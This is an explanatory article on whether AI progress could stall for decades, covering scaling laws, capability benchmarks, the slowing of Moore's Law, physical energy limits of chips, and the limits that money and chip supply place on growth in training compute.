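# Ways AI progress could stall for decades: chip limits, exhausted training text and unforeseen obstacles

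## What would count as AI progress stalling for decades?

AI progress would count as stalled if the best AI systems improved at only a small fraction of their recent pace for twenty years or more. A slowdown is any fall in that pace, however small or brief. No stall is under way in December 2026. People worry about one because the inputs behind recent progress have grown at rates that few things sustain. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that multiplies it by about 3,000 in five years. For that growth to continue, the supply of money, chip factories, electricity and written text would all have to keep up, or developers would have to find ways around the shortages.

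### How developers build these systems

The best general-purpose AI systems are large language models, programs that read and write text and computer code. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unforeseen" might become "un", "fore" and "seen". Training a model means setting its parameters, the adjustable numbers it contains. A large model has many billions of them.

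Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has the model guess each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the right tokens become slightly more likely. The model picks up the rules of grammar and the facts of chemistry without anyone programming them in, because they help it guess. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes most other training techniques as ways of drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created.

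The main one of those techniques is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as math problems or programming jobs, and training adjusts its parameters according to whether it succeeds. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", o1-preview and o1-mini, which were trained this way to get better at working through intermediate steps before answering. Each time someone asks a question, these steps add to inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to produce its answers. A model often does better if it can reason for longer, so a developer with more chips can now use them either for training or for answering questions.

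### What sets the amount of training compute

Engineers count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that its developer spends on training it, and it is a product of four factors:

training compute = spending × price-performance × share of hardware used × training duration

Spending here means the dollar value of the hardware used in the training run. Price-performance is the FLOP per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Chips sit idle part of the time, waiting for data and for one another, so the run gets only a share of their rated speed. Duration is the length of the run in seconds.

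A training run that uses $1 billion of hardware for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would take about 10^26 FLOP if each dollar buys 30 billion FLOP per second and the hardware achieves 40% of its rated speed. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about five times as much.

Two of the four factors cannot grow much further. The share of hardware used cannot pass 100%, so a developer at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5, or about seven months of growth at fivefold a year. Extending a run from 100 days to a full year multiplies the compute by 3.65, which is also less than a year's growth, and delays the model by almost nine months. Over decades, the growth has to come from spending and price-performance. Price-performance improves much more slowly than fivefold a year, and companies have made up most of the difference by spending more. Epoch AI's *Our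 latest work*, a running list of its findings, reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

### Why each gain costs a multiple of the last

More training compute gives a better model, with diminishing returns regular enough to put in a formula. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. The standard form, which Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, set out before testing where it breaks down, is:

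L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen before. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to experiments. A/N^a is the error from the model being too small, and B/D^b is the error from training it on too little text. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, because no model could predict some parts of the text, such as the surname a novelist picks for a minor character.

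Suppose both exponents are 0.3. Halving A/N^a then takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, times as many parameters, and halving B/D^b takes about ten times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, because training uses about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Halving both terms therefore takes about a hundred times the compute. If the loss started 0.4 above the floor E, the first hundredfold increase would bring it to 0.2 above, the second to 0.1, and the third to 0.05. At fivefold growth a year, each increase takes just under three years. Exponential growth in compute therefore reduces the loss by smaller and smaller amounts, and if compute stopped growing, the loss would stop falling unless methods improved.

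A developer with a fixed budget of compute also has to divide it between parameters and tokens. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss. By that rule, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 200 billion tokens, and training it takes 6 × 10 billion × 200 billion, or 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 trillion tokens and a hundred times the compute. The need for text thus grows only as the square root of compute, but the stock of human writing is finite.

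The formula assumes that models train on fresh text. It fitted badly when Xu and colleagues trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on the same sets of 100 to 400 million tokens. The formula implies that a shortage of text harms a large model no more than a small one, but in their runs the harm grew with the size of the model.

A given loss also does not correspond to a known set of abilities. On OpenAI's test data, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. It expects loss to fall more slowly as models near the floor, with each small improvement bringing a larger leap in intelligence. This is a conjecture, since OpenAI does not know where the floor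 is, but it is a reason not to assume that capability gains are shrinking because improvements in loss are.

### How fast the best systems are improving

Benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models, have a different weakness. Each one separates models only over a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI infers how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them. The units are arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it, so a change in slope is a change in the pace of progress. When the index launched, five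 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's fit to data as of September 1, 2026. Models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which went further back and dated the acceleration to April 2024, estimated about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. The size of the acceleration depends on the models and dates chosen, but it is large in both analyses.

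The 14-point line, extended to mid-November 2026, reaches about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Epoch AI reported in its November 11 newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, at the top of that range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it within days, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, and Epoch AI's list of findings to December 3 shows no newer record. Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the index on November 4, after fitting the trend, so the gap between the record and the line is approximate, but these scores show no sign of a slowdown.

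A tenth of the recent pace is a fair reading of "a small fraction", though the phrase has no exact cutoff. In a stall at that rate, the best models would gain 1.4 points a year. Over twenty years they would gain 28 points, about as much as they now gain in two.

### Slowdowns, plateaus and slow adoption

If the pace dropped from 14 points a year to 6, that would be a noticeable slowdown but not a stall, since it would only bring back the pace of 2023 and 2024. A three-year halt while utilities built power stations would not be a stall either. But nobody could tell such a halt from the start of a stall by looking at the scores alone. Only its cause would give any clue to how long it would last.

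A plateau on one measure can also mislead. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet GPT-4 scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5.2 scored 153. Mowshowitz credits almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to the training that follows pretraining and to the shift to reasoning models. The loss began to fall again from GPT-5.3 on. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is due to how OpenAI measured the loss, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. If the plateau was real, someone who tracked only pretraining would have concluded that progress had stalled when it was accelerating.

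Slow adoption by businesses is separate from a stall in AI progress. The newsletter essay *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*, from June 2026, describes frontier models that keep improving quickly and asks whether businesses are keeping up. A company may take years to reorganize its work around a new tool, during which economic figures can stay flat even as the models improve quickly. Conversely, firms might keep finding new uses for years after the models had stopped improving.

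Falling short of human workers is not a stall either, because a stall depends on how fast models are improving, not on the level they have reached. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

### Three kinds of cause and three tests

Most possible causes of a stall are of three kinds. First, an input may stop growing, because chips stop getting cheaper, investors stop paying, or developers run out of text. In the scaling law, if D is fixed, the term B/D^b stays the same however many parameters the developer adds. Second, an input may keep growing but stop helping, as when the loss is so close to E that little is left to remove, or when ten times as much reinforcement learning brings hardly any new ability. Third, a needed idea may be missing, so that no amount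 of today's inputs would produce some ability that the systems lack. This last kind is the hardest to assess because there is no supply to measure or trend to extrapolate.

A cause of any kind has to pass three tests before it can produce a stall.

- **Does it bind?** A shortage binds if progress would go faster without it. Text can be scarce without binding, if chips run short first. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, judges compute to be the tighter limit of the two for general-purpose language models.
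- **Can something else replace what runs short?** Synthetic data, which AI models write, might stand in for human text. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less computation or less data, might stand in for chips, and AI that does AI research could speed it up. But Epoch AI cites some evidence that researchers need growing compute to develop new methods in the first place. If so, a shortage of chips would hold back its own replacement.
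- **Would the shortage last for decades?** A shortage of chips that new factories end in five years fails this test, however badly it hurts in the meantime.

The first test has the most evidence and the third has the least. Epoch AI argues that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can each keep growing exponentially to 2030. It considers a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, or bottlenecks in the supply of chips or energy the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown. This analysis is useful for the next few years, but a stall that began in 2030 would have to last until 2050 to count. Spending cannot outgrow the economy for that long, so any growth in training compute would increasingly have to come from improvements in hardware price-performance.

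## Is Moore's Law ending, and does AI hardware still depend on it?

Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, has slowed, and most of the gains in speed and energy efficiency that came with it ended about twenty years ago. The price-performance of AI chips has still risen by about 49% a year since 2023. Chip designers did this largely by getting more useful arithmetic out of each transistor, and much of that gain is available only once. If it ran out today, AI developers would lose about a quarter of their growth in computing power. They would lose a far larger share in the 2030s or 2040s, when their spending can no longer grow so fast.

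### What Moore and Dennard described

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a chip does arithmetic by turning billions of them on and off. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, looked at how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each component as cheap as possible. If there are too few, the cost of packaging the chip is spread over only those few components, and if there are too many, a defect is likely to ruin the chip. Moore observed that the cheapest number had roughly doubled every year and expected it to keep doing so for a decade, reaching about 65,000 in 1975. That year he revised his forecast, predicting that the doubling would slow to about every two years by the end of the 1970s. People now call the two-year version Moore's Law. Doubling every two years gives a 32-fold increase in a decade, compared with a thousandfold increase from doubling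 every year.

Moore's observation was about the number and cost of transistors on a chip. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out why smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Suppose every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of 1.4, which halves its area, and the voltage falls by the same factor. The energy needed to switch the transistor once is proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance (the charge the transistor stores per volt) and V is the voltage. C falls by a factor of 1.4 and V² by a factor of 2, so the energy falls by a factor of about 2.8. The smaller transistor can also switch 1.4 times as often. It therefore uses half the power, and because twice as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip gets no hotter. Each generation brought twice as many transistors and 40% more speed for the same power.

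Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and it ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage stopped falling as fast. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off. At room temperature, the voltage on its controlling gate has to change by at least 60 millivolts to cut the current tenfold, however small the transistor is. Lowering the operating voltage therefore leaves less room to turn the transistor fully off, and the leakage grows exponentially. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to about 1.2 volts in the mid-2000s, which cut the energy used each time a transistor switches by a factor of 17. They have since fallen only to about 0.7 volts, which cut that energy by a further factor of 3.

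With the voltage fixed, a 1.4-fold shrink lowers the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4. A chip with twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often, would then draw twice the power in the same area. Manufacturers gave up the extra speed to avoid this. Clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes per second, have been roughly flat since 2004, according to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk. The chip designer Arm links the same change to a slowdown in energy efficiency, with computations per joule doubling every 18 months from 1945 to 2000 but only about every 2.6 years since.

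### How much Moore's Law has slowed

The newest evidence on transistor counts comes from the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and a team at MIT, who have compiled a database of processors going back decades. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) compares the average number of transistors per CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor, in each year from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years. Koomey concludes that Moore's Law is "definitely slowing".

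The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis of Wikipedia's list of processors, is less conclusive. It finds a doubling time of 2.12 years from 1970 to 2026, with 2.08 years in the earlier half of the data and 2.44 years in the later half. But recent chips vary so much that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Koomey's purpose-built database deserves more weight than a Wikipedia list that mixes many sorts of processor. Even this small slowdown, if real, would cut growth over twenty years from about 780-fold to about 290-fold.

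Transistor counts per chip can also make the trend look stronger than it is. Jacobs notes in *The microchip era may be ending* that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, sells a product with 208 billion transistors. Nvidia's 2022 chip, the H100, had 80 billion. But the newer product, from the Blackwell generation, consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, with about 104 billion transistors each. The number per piece rose by only 30%, and customers have to pay for the second piece.

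### What a "2-nanometre" chip is

Manufacturers name each generation of their technology after a length, and the newest in mass production is "2 nm", though nothing on the chip is that size. The number once tracked the length of a transistor's gate, but now it gets smaller with each generation by convention. In chips of this class, the gates sit about 45 to 50 nanometres apart and the finest wires about 20 to 32 nanometres apart, according to *Основа наших технологій*, an explainer from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал. It gives the density of the 2 nm process from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, as about 313 million transistors per square millimetre. Each transistor therefore takes up about 3,200 square nanometres, the area of a square 57 nanometres on a side. Intel's and Samsung's rival processes fit about a quarter fewer transistors into the same area.

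TSMC's figures for the move from 3 nm to 2 nm are modest. A typical chip gets about 15% more transistors in the same area. It can run 10% to 15% faster at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. At 15% per generation, density would take five generations to double, where one used to be enough. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam* reports that, across the industry, each step is harder and more expensive and brings a smaller benefit.

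Shrinking has slowed even more for memory than for the transistors that do arithmetic. Processors keep the data they need soonest in SRAM, a fast memory on the chip itself. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell took up 0.021 square micrometres in both its 5 nm generation and the main version of its 3 nm generation. The 2 nm generation shrank it by about a sixth. Most of a model's parameters sit in DRAM, the main memory, on separate chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2024 that DRAM density once rose about a hundredfold in a decade but had only doubled in the most recent decade.

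This matters for AI because fetching a number from memory can take far more energy than computing with it. Mark Horowitz of Stanford calculated in 2014 that, with the technology of a few years earlier, multiplying two 16-bit numbers took about 1 picojoule, while accessing DRAM took 1,300 to 2,600. Memory speed has also improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Google's TPU v7, an AI chip from 2025, does 16-bit arithmetic fifty times as fast as the TPU v2 from 2017 but reads its memory only about twelve times as fast.

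Slow memory has not yet held back AI as much as some people expected. The Asterisk essay calculated that if memory speed were the limit, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030, and a model on the scale expected of GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. Training compute more than tripled within about two years. Engineers reused each number many times once it was on the chip, spread models over many processors, and paid for faster memory made of stacked DRAM.

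Manufacturing costs have risen in the meantime. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated in 2023 that a large factory for 2 nm chips would cost about $28 billion, compared with $20 billion for 3 nm chips. ASML's newest lithography machine, which projects the pattern of a circuit onto silicon, costs about $380 million, according to Jacobs. When a factory's cost rises faster than the number of transistors it can produce, smaller transistors stop being cheaper. Asterisk, using IBS data, finds that this happened with the 28 nm generation in 2011 and that the cost per transistor has risen since. Moore's original observation was about the cheapest way to make a component, and in that sense Moore's Law may have ended fifteen years ago.

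### How much further transistors can shrink

Quantum tunnelling is the main physical obstacle to making silicon transistors much smaller. The gate turns a transistor off by creating an energy barrier across the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. An electron has a small chance of passing through the barrier even when it lacks the energy to go over it, and that chance grows exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. 24 Канал explains that electrons begin to flow through a switched-off transistor when its channel is shorter than about 10 nanometres. Heat is another obstacle, because fitting more transistors into a square millimetre of chip increases the power it uses, and very thin layers of silicon conduct heat poorly.

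Manufacturers have responded by changing the transistor's shape. In the 2 nm generation, the gate wraps around all four sides of thin horizontal sheets of silicon, which gives it better control over the current and reduces leakage. The next large step is to stack transistors. Chips use two complementary types, one that conducts when its gate voltage is high and one when it is low, and these now sit side by side. Putting one on top of the other would save up to half the area.

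The Belgian research centre imec, which develops manufacturing methods with the large chip companies, has published a roadmap for these changes. Its 2022 version had a new generation every two years, from 2 nm in 2024 to "A2", or 0.2 nm, in 2036. Transistors stacked in pairs were to arrive in 2032, and channels made of materials a few atoms thick in 2036. imec expected the intermediate design, which separates the two types of transistor with a thin wall, to run 10% faster than today's at the same power, or to use 24% less power at the same speed. The distance between the finest wires falls only from 21 nanometres to between 12 and 16 over the whole roadmap, so most of the later gain in density comes from building upward.

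The first date on the roadmap has already slipped, since TSMC began mass production of 2 nm chips in late 2025, but in June 2026 IBM showed a prototype of a later step, a stacked design that doubles the density of transistors. The obstacle is more likely to be cost than feasibility, since a manufacturer has to pay for the processing steps of each added layer. Heat from the lower layers also has to escape through the upper ones. Stacking can therefore keep increasing the number of transistors per square millimetre for another ten or fifteen years without making computation much cheaper.

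### The minimum energy of a computation

Physics also sets a limit that does not depend on the design of the transistor. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure the memory could be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one. Its entropy, a measure of the number of possible arrangements, has therefore fallen by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, and they gain it as heat:

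minimum energy = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the result is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule could power 3.5 × 10^20 erasures, according to MeteoWeb's *Il limite termodinamico del calcolo* (2026).

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's B200 can do about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers while drawing 1,000 watts, or about 4.4 × 10^-13 joules per operation. That is enough energy for about 150 million erasures at the minimum. Each operation erases many bits, however, as its circuits work through intermediate results. If it erases a thousand, which is only a rough guess, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum. An October 2026 analysis in *MIT Technology Review*, as summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026), similarly puts today's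 chips less than six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, above Landauer's limit. It finds that computing is closer to its physical limit in energy than in any other respect. In speed, the gap is about 35 orders of magnitude.

Ordinary chips cannot get close to Landauer's limit. Their transistors need enough energy to switch reliably despite thermal noise, the wires between them must be charged and discharged, and some current always leaks. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated each of these losses for CMOS, the technology behind practically all current processors. Their central estimate of the best possible efficiency was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times better than processors at the time. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how short the wires can become and how many transistors each operation needs.

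The energy efficiency of AI supercomputers has improved about 1.34-fold a year, according to a 2025 study that Heffernan cites in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. At that rate, the remaining 200-fold gain would take about 18 years, which puts the limit in the early 2040s. But training compute has been growing fivefold a year, and a 200-fold gain in efficiency would cover only three years and four months of that growth. The rest would have to come from using more electricity.

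In principle, reversible computers and optical chips could get around the CMOS limit. Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo every step, could use less energy than the bound. Optical chips compute with light, which could save much of the energy used to charge wires. According to Asterisk, the channels that carry light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide, which makes it hard to fit many on a chip. Neither approach has produced a processor that competes with CMOS for training large models.

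### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

In 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down how the company had made single chips about a thousand times faster at running AI models between the K20X of 2012 and the H100 of 2022.

| Source of the gain | Factor over ten years | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 4-bit numbers are already in use |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 | At most about 1.3 |
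| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | Smaller and costlier steps |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | Depends on how many parameters a model can lose |

The four factors multiply to 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, smaller transistors supplied only 13% of the improvement. That figure probably understates their importance, because the other gains depended on them too. The H100 has about eleven times as many transistors as the K20X, and a designer limited to the 7 billion transistors of 2012 could not have built all the new arithmetic circuits.

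The largest factor came from storing numbers with fewer digits. A circuit that multiplies two numbers handles every pair of digits, so its size grows roughly with the square of their length. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes the numbers four times shorter and the multiplier about sixteen times smaller. Neural networks still work well with shorter numbers because a small rounding error in one of billions of parameters hardly changes the output. In 2025 Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, on 10 trillion tokens, and it did about as well as one trained in 8-bit. But designers can halve the length only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1, and a number that can take only four or two values carries little information, so this source of improvement is close to its end.

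The second factor came from reducing overhead. Before a processor does any arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction, which uses about 30 picojoules by Dally's figures. In older chips, that instruction might carry out one multiplication and one addition, which use only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy went into overhead. Newer chips have instructions that each multiply whole blocks of numbers, using about 110 picojoules for the arithmetic. If designers now eliminated the overhead, they would save just over a fifth of the energy, making the chip at most 1.3 times as efficient.

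Sparsity works because many of a network's parameters can be set to zero with little harm. The H100 has circuits that skip multiplications by zero when two of every four parameters are zero, which can double its speed. Developers could in theory set more parameters to zero, but the model's accuracy eventually suffers, and many developers do not use even the existing feature.

Companies can also build larger chips. Lithography machines can print a single piece of silicon of at most about 800 square millimetres, so a bigger processor must either combine several pieces or take up an entire wafer, the disc of silicon on which factories make chips. The American company Cerebras makes a wafer-sized processor with four trillion transistors and, according to Jacobs, 7,000 times the memory bandwidth of the best conventional chips. Wafer-sized chips move data over shorter distances, which saves time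 and energy. But they are expensive and hard to make, according to Shivam in *Scaling to stacking, chipmakers look beyond Moore's Law to boost computing*. Stacking separate chips also shortens the distances, but today's methods create far fewer connections between two layers than exist within one.

Gains of this kind are uneven across Nvidia's latest chips. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives Epoch AI's comparison of chips by how many requests they could serve at once when a model works as an agent with a very long text already in memory. By this measure, one GB300, from 2025, equals eight H200s, the improved version of the H100 that came before Blackwell. The GB300's advantage in peak arithmetic is much smaller, and most of the difference comes from more memory, faster links between chips and numbers stored in fewer bits. Nvidia's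 next design, Vera Rubin, improves on the GB300 only about 2.2-fold. These are modelled figures, and in a test with a real AI model the GB300 reached about half its predicted speed.

Designing a chip for a single job still helps, though by less than it used to. OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip built only for running finished models, does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell chips in benchmark results reported by the newsletter The Signal (2026). Part of that advantage came from design changes proposed by OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI estimates reduced the area of logic circuits by 13% in one main part of the chip and 10% in another. Savings like these roughly match the extra density of the 2 nm generation and need no new factory. Each further round should save less, however, because the circuit for a given calculation can only be made so small.

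### What a dollar of hardware buys

Price-performance is the most important figure for training compute, and it has held up well. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them, so widely sold chips count for more. Between 1940 and 2001, the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew by about 51% a year, according to historical data reported in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. The price of AI computation has thus been falling about as fast as the price of computing did in the best decades of Moore's Law, even though transistors have apparently stopped getting cheaper.

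If transistors don't get cheaper, a dollar can buy more computation only if each transistor does more of it or the seller takes less profit. Shorter numbers and better instructions let each transistor do more. The table behind Epoch AI's estimate suggests that profit margins also matter. For the last quarter of 2025, it lists Nvidia's GB300 at 2.33 times the performance per dollar of the H100 and H200, Amazon's Trainium2 at 4.38 times and Google's TPU v6e at 5.88 times. The two best values are chips that cloud companies designed for themselves, and a likely reason is that these companies do not pay Nvidia's profit margin. A developer can save money by switching to such a chip, but can make that saving only once.

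The 49% figure also covers less than four years, a period in which Nvidia replaced one generation of chips with a much better one, so it is weak evidence about the next twenty years. If the rate continued that long, a dollar would buy about 2,900 times as much computation. If only the contribution of smaller transistors continued, at Dally's 2.5-fold a decade, it would buy about six times as much. The true figure will probably be somewhere in between, and the gap between these estimates is the main reason the end of Moore's Law matters to AI.

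### What the end of shrinking would do to AI progress

The first test is whether the shortage binds, and that depends on the date. Training compute grows fivefold a year. Better price-performance contributes a factor of 1.49, and everything else, mostly higher spending, contributes a factor of about 3.4. If chips stopped improving tomorrow, compute could still grow about 3.4-fold a year, a mild slowdown to about three quarters of the present pace on a logarithmic scale.

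The effect would be much larger once spending could grow only as fast as the economy, say 3% a year. If price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, training compute would grow about 1.53-fold a year, or 27% of the present pace. If price-performance improved by only 10% a year, roughly what smaller transistors alone gave Nvidia, compute would grow at 8% of the present pace. AI progress would stall at a rate that low unless better methods made up the difference, though the best systems might not slow as much as compute because progress depends on methods too.

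Better software and chip designs can replace some of the performance gains that used to come from shrinking transistors. Charles Leiserson of MIT and six other computer scientists argued in 2020 that computing would keep improving through software, algorithms and hardware architecture once miniaturization ended. As an example, they multiplied two large matrices, the kind of calculation that dominates AI. A simple Python program took about seven hours. After they rewrote it in a faster language, spread the work over 18 processor cores, arranged the data to stay in fast memory, and used the chip's special instructions, it took 0.4 seconds on the same machine, more than 60,000 times faster.

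AI developers cannot repeat that gain because their programs were highly optimized from the start, and fuller use of their hardware could make them only about 2.5 times faster. Leiserson and colleagues expected such gains to be irregular and to shrink as programmers studied each kind of calculation more closely. Their argument about algorithms is more promising for AI.

The falling cost of running models shows how much improved algorithms can contribute. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, a 49% yearly improvement in chips accounts for only about a sixth of that. Most of the rest must come from better models and competition between sellers. Pplware reports that the cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance, at 66%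 a quarter, and that the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later, which is still almost fivefold a year. But these figures measure how quickly an existing ability becomes cheaper. Developers had ever more computing power throughout the period, so the figures do not show that they could reach new abilities at the same pace without that growth.

The third test is whether the shortage would last for decades. If transistors stopped shrinking around 2040, a new kind of switch could in principle restart the improvement. Kressel, writing for the OECD, argues that electronics has repeatedly reached diminishing returns along one line of development, then sped up again because of an unexpected innovation. A recent example is the move from general-purpose processors to GPUs for AI, which came just after Dennard scaling ended and has kept price-performance improving for more than a decade.

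New chip technology can take more than 30 years to get from the laboratory to the factory. A team at Toshiba demonstrated a transistor with a gate all around its channel in 1988, and Samsung first put one into mass production in 2022. Extreme ultraviolet light now prints the finest features on advanced chips. Researchers in Japan projected the first images with it in 1986, and factories began to use it at scale in 2019. Any replacement for CMOS in the early 2040s should therefore already exist in a laboratory. Candidates exist, including atom-thin channels, optical switches and reversible logic, but only atom-thin channels are on imec's roadmap, and transistors with such channels would still be a kind of CMOS. If none of the others works at scale, the limit on energy per operation could last for decades, so this cause comes closer to passing the third test than a shortage of factories would.

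This argument is weakest on timing. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that ordinary chips won't reach their limit until about 2040, although improvement could slow well before then as the one-off gains run out. A stall that begins in 2030 would therefore need another cause as well, such as an end to the growth in spending.

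## How long can money, factories and electricity keep computing power growing?

Training compute can probably keep growing at close to its recent pace until about 2028 to 2030. After that, growth will depend on how fast chip budgets and factory output rise, and neither can keep multiplying unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. Training compute would then grow perhaps 1.5-fold a year, about a quarter of the recent pace on a logarithmic scale. A shortage of memory or electricity could start that slowdown a few years earlier, but the limit on money is most likely to last for decades.

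### More chips and longer runs

Developers have increased training compute mainly by using more chips for longer. Epoch AI split the growth since 2018, about 4.2-fold a year, into three parts. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the total. Some of the gain from faster chips also came from higher spending, since a faster chip usually costs more.

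Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in compute. Chips and training methods improve while a run is under way, so a developer who starts later can finish with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that, for this reason, runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. To keep compute growing as fast after that, developers will have to buy or rent even more chips.

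### If budgets stop rising

In *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2025) calculated how much growth in computing power would slow if spending stopped rising. The calculation starts from the hardware used for the largest models.

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10^18 | Not estimated |
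| 2024 | About 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips (OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas) | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |

The speed rises about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost rises about 2.35-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, the 2028 system would cost about $140 billion, which Nesov considered just about plausible. The 2030 system would cost about $770 billion, and probably nobody would pay that unless AI had become far more useful by then. Once budgets level off, computing power grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, which is 1.4-fold a year according to the essay.

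Growing 3.55-fold a year for six years multiplies computing power by about 2,000. At 1.4-fold a year, the same increase takes 22.6 years (ln 2,000 / ln 1.4), so the next 2,000-fold increase would not be complete until about 2050. The date depends heavily on how fast price-performance improves. At the recent rate of 49% a year, the wait would be 19 years, and at the 10% a year that Nvidia gained from smaller transistors alone, it would be about 80.

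One of several commenters who challenged these figures pointed out that Nvidia's profit margin inflates the cost of a system, and that competition could remove most of that margin. Nesov replied that this could save at most 60% of the cost, which is equivalent to less than three years of growth at 1.4-fold a year. If developers made this one-off saving before 2029, it would add to growth in the fast period and make the slow period look even slower by comparison.

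Another commenter estimated the growth of training compute from the supply of chips instead of money. This estimate multiplies the computing power of each square millimetre of silicon, the area of AI chips that factories produce, and the share of those chips used in one training run. In the near term, the commenter expected these to grow 1.35-fold, 1.65-fold and 1.5-fold a year, or 3.3-fold in total, close to the figure from spending. The share used in one run must eventually stop growing. For the following decades, the commenter guessed that computing power per square millimetre would grow 1.2-fold a year and chip area 1.3-fold, or 1.56-fold in total.

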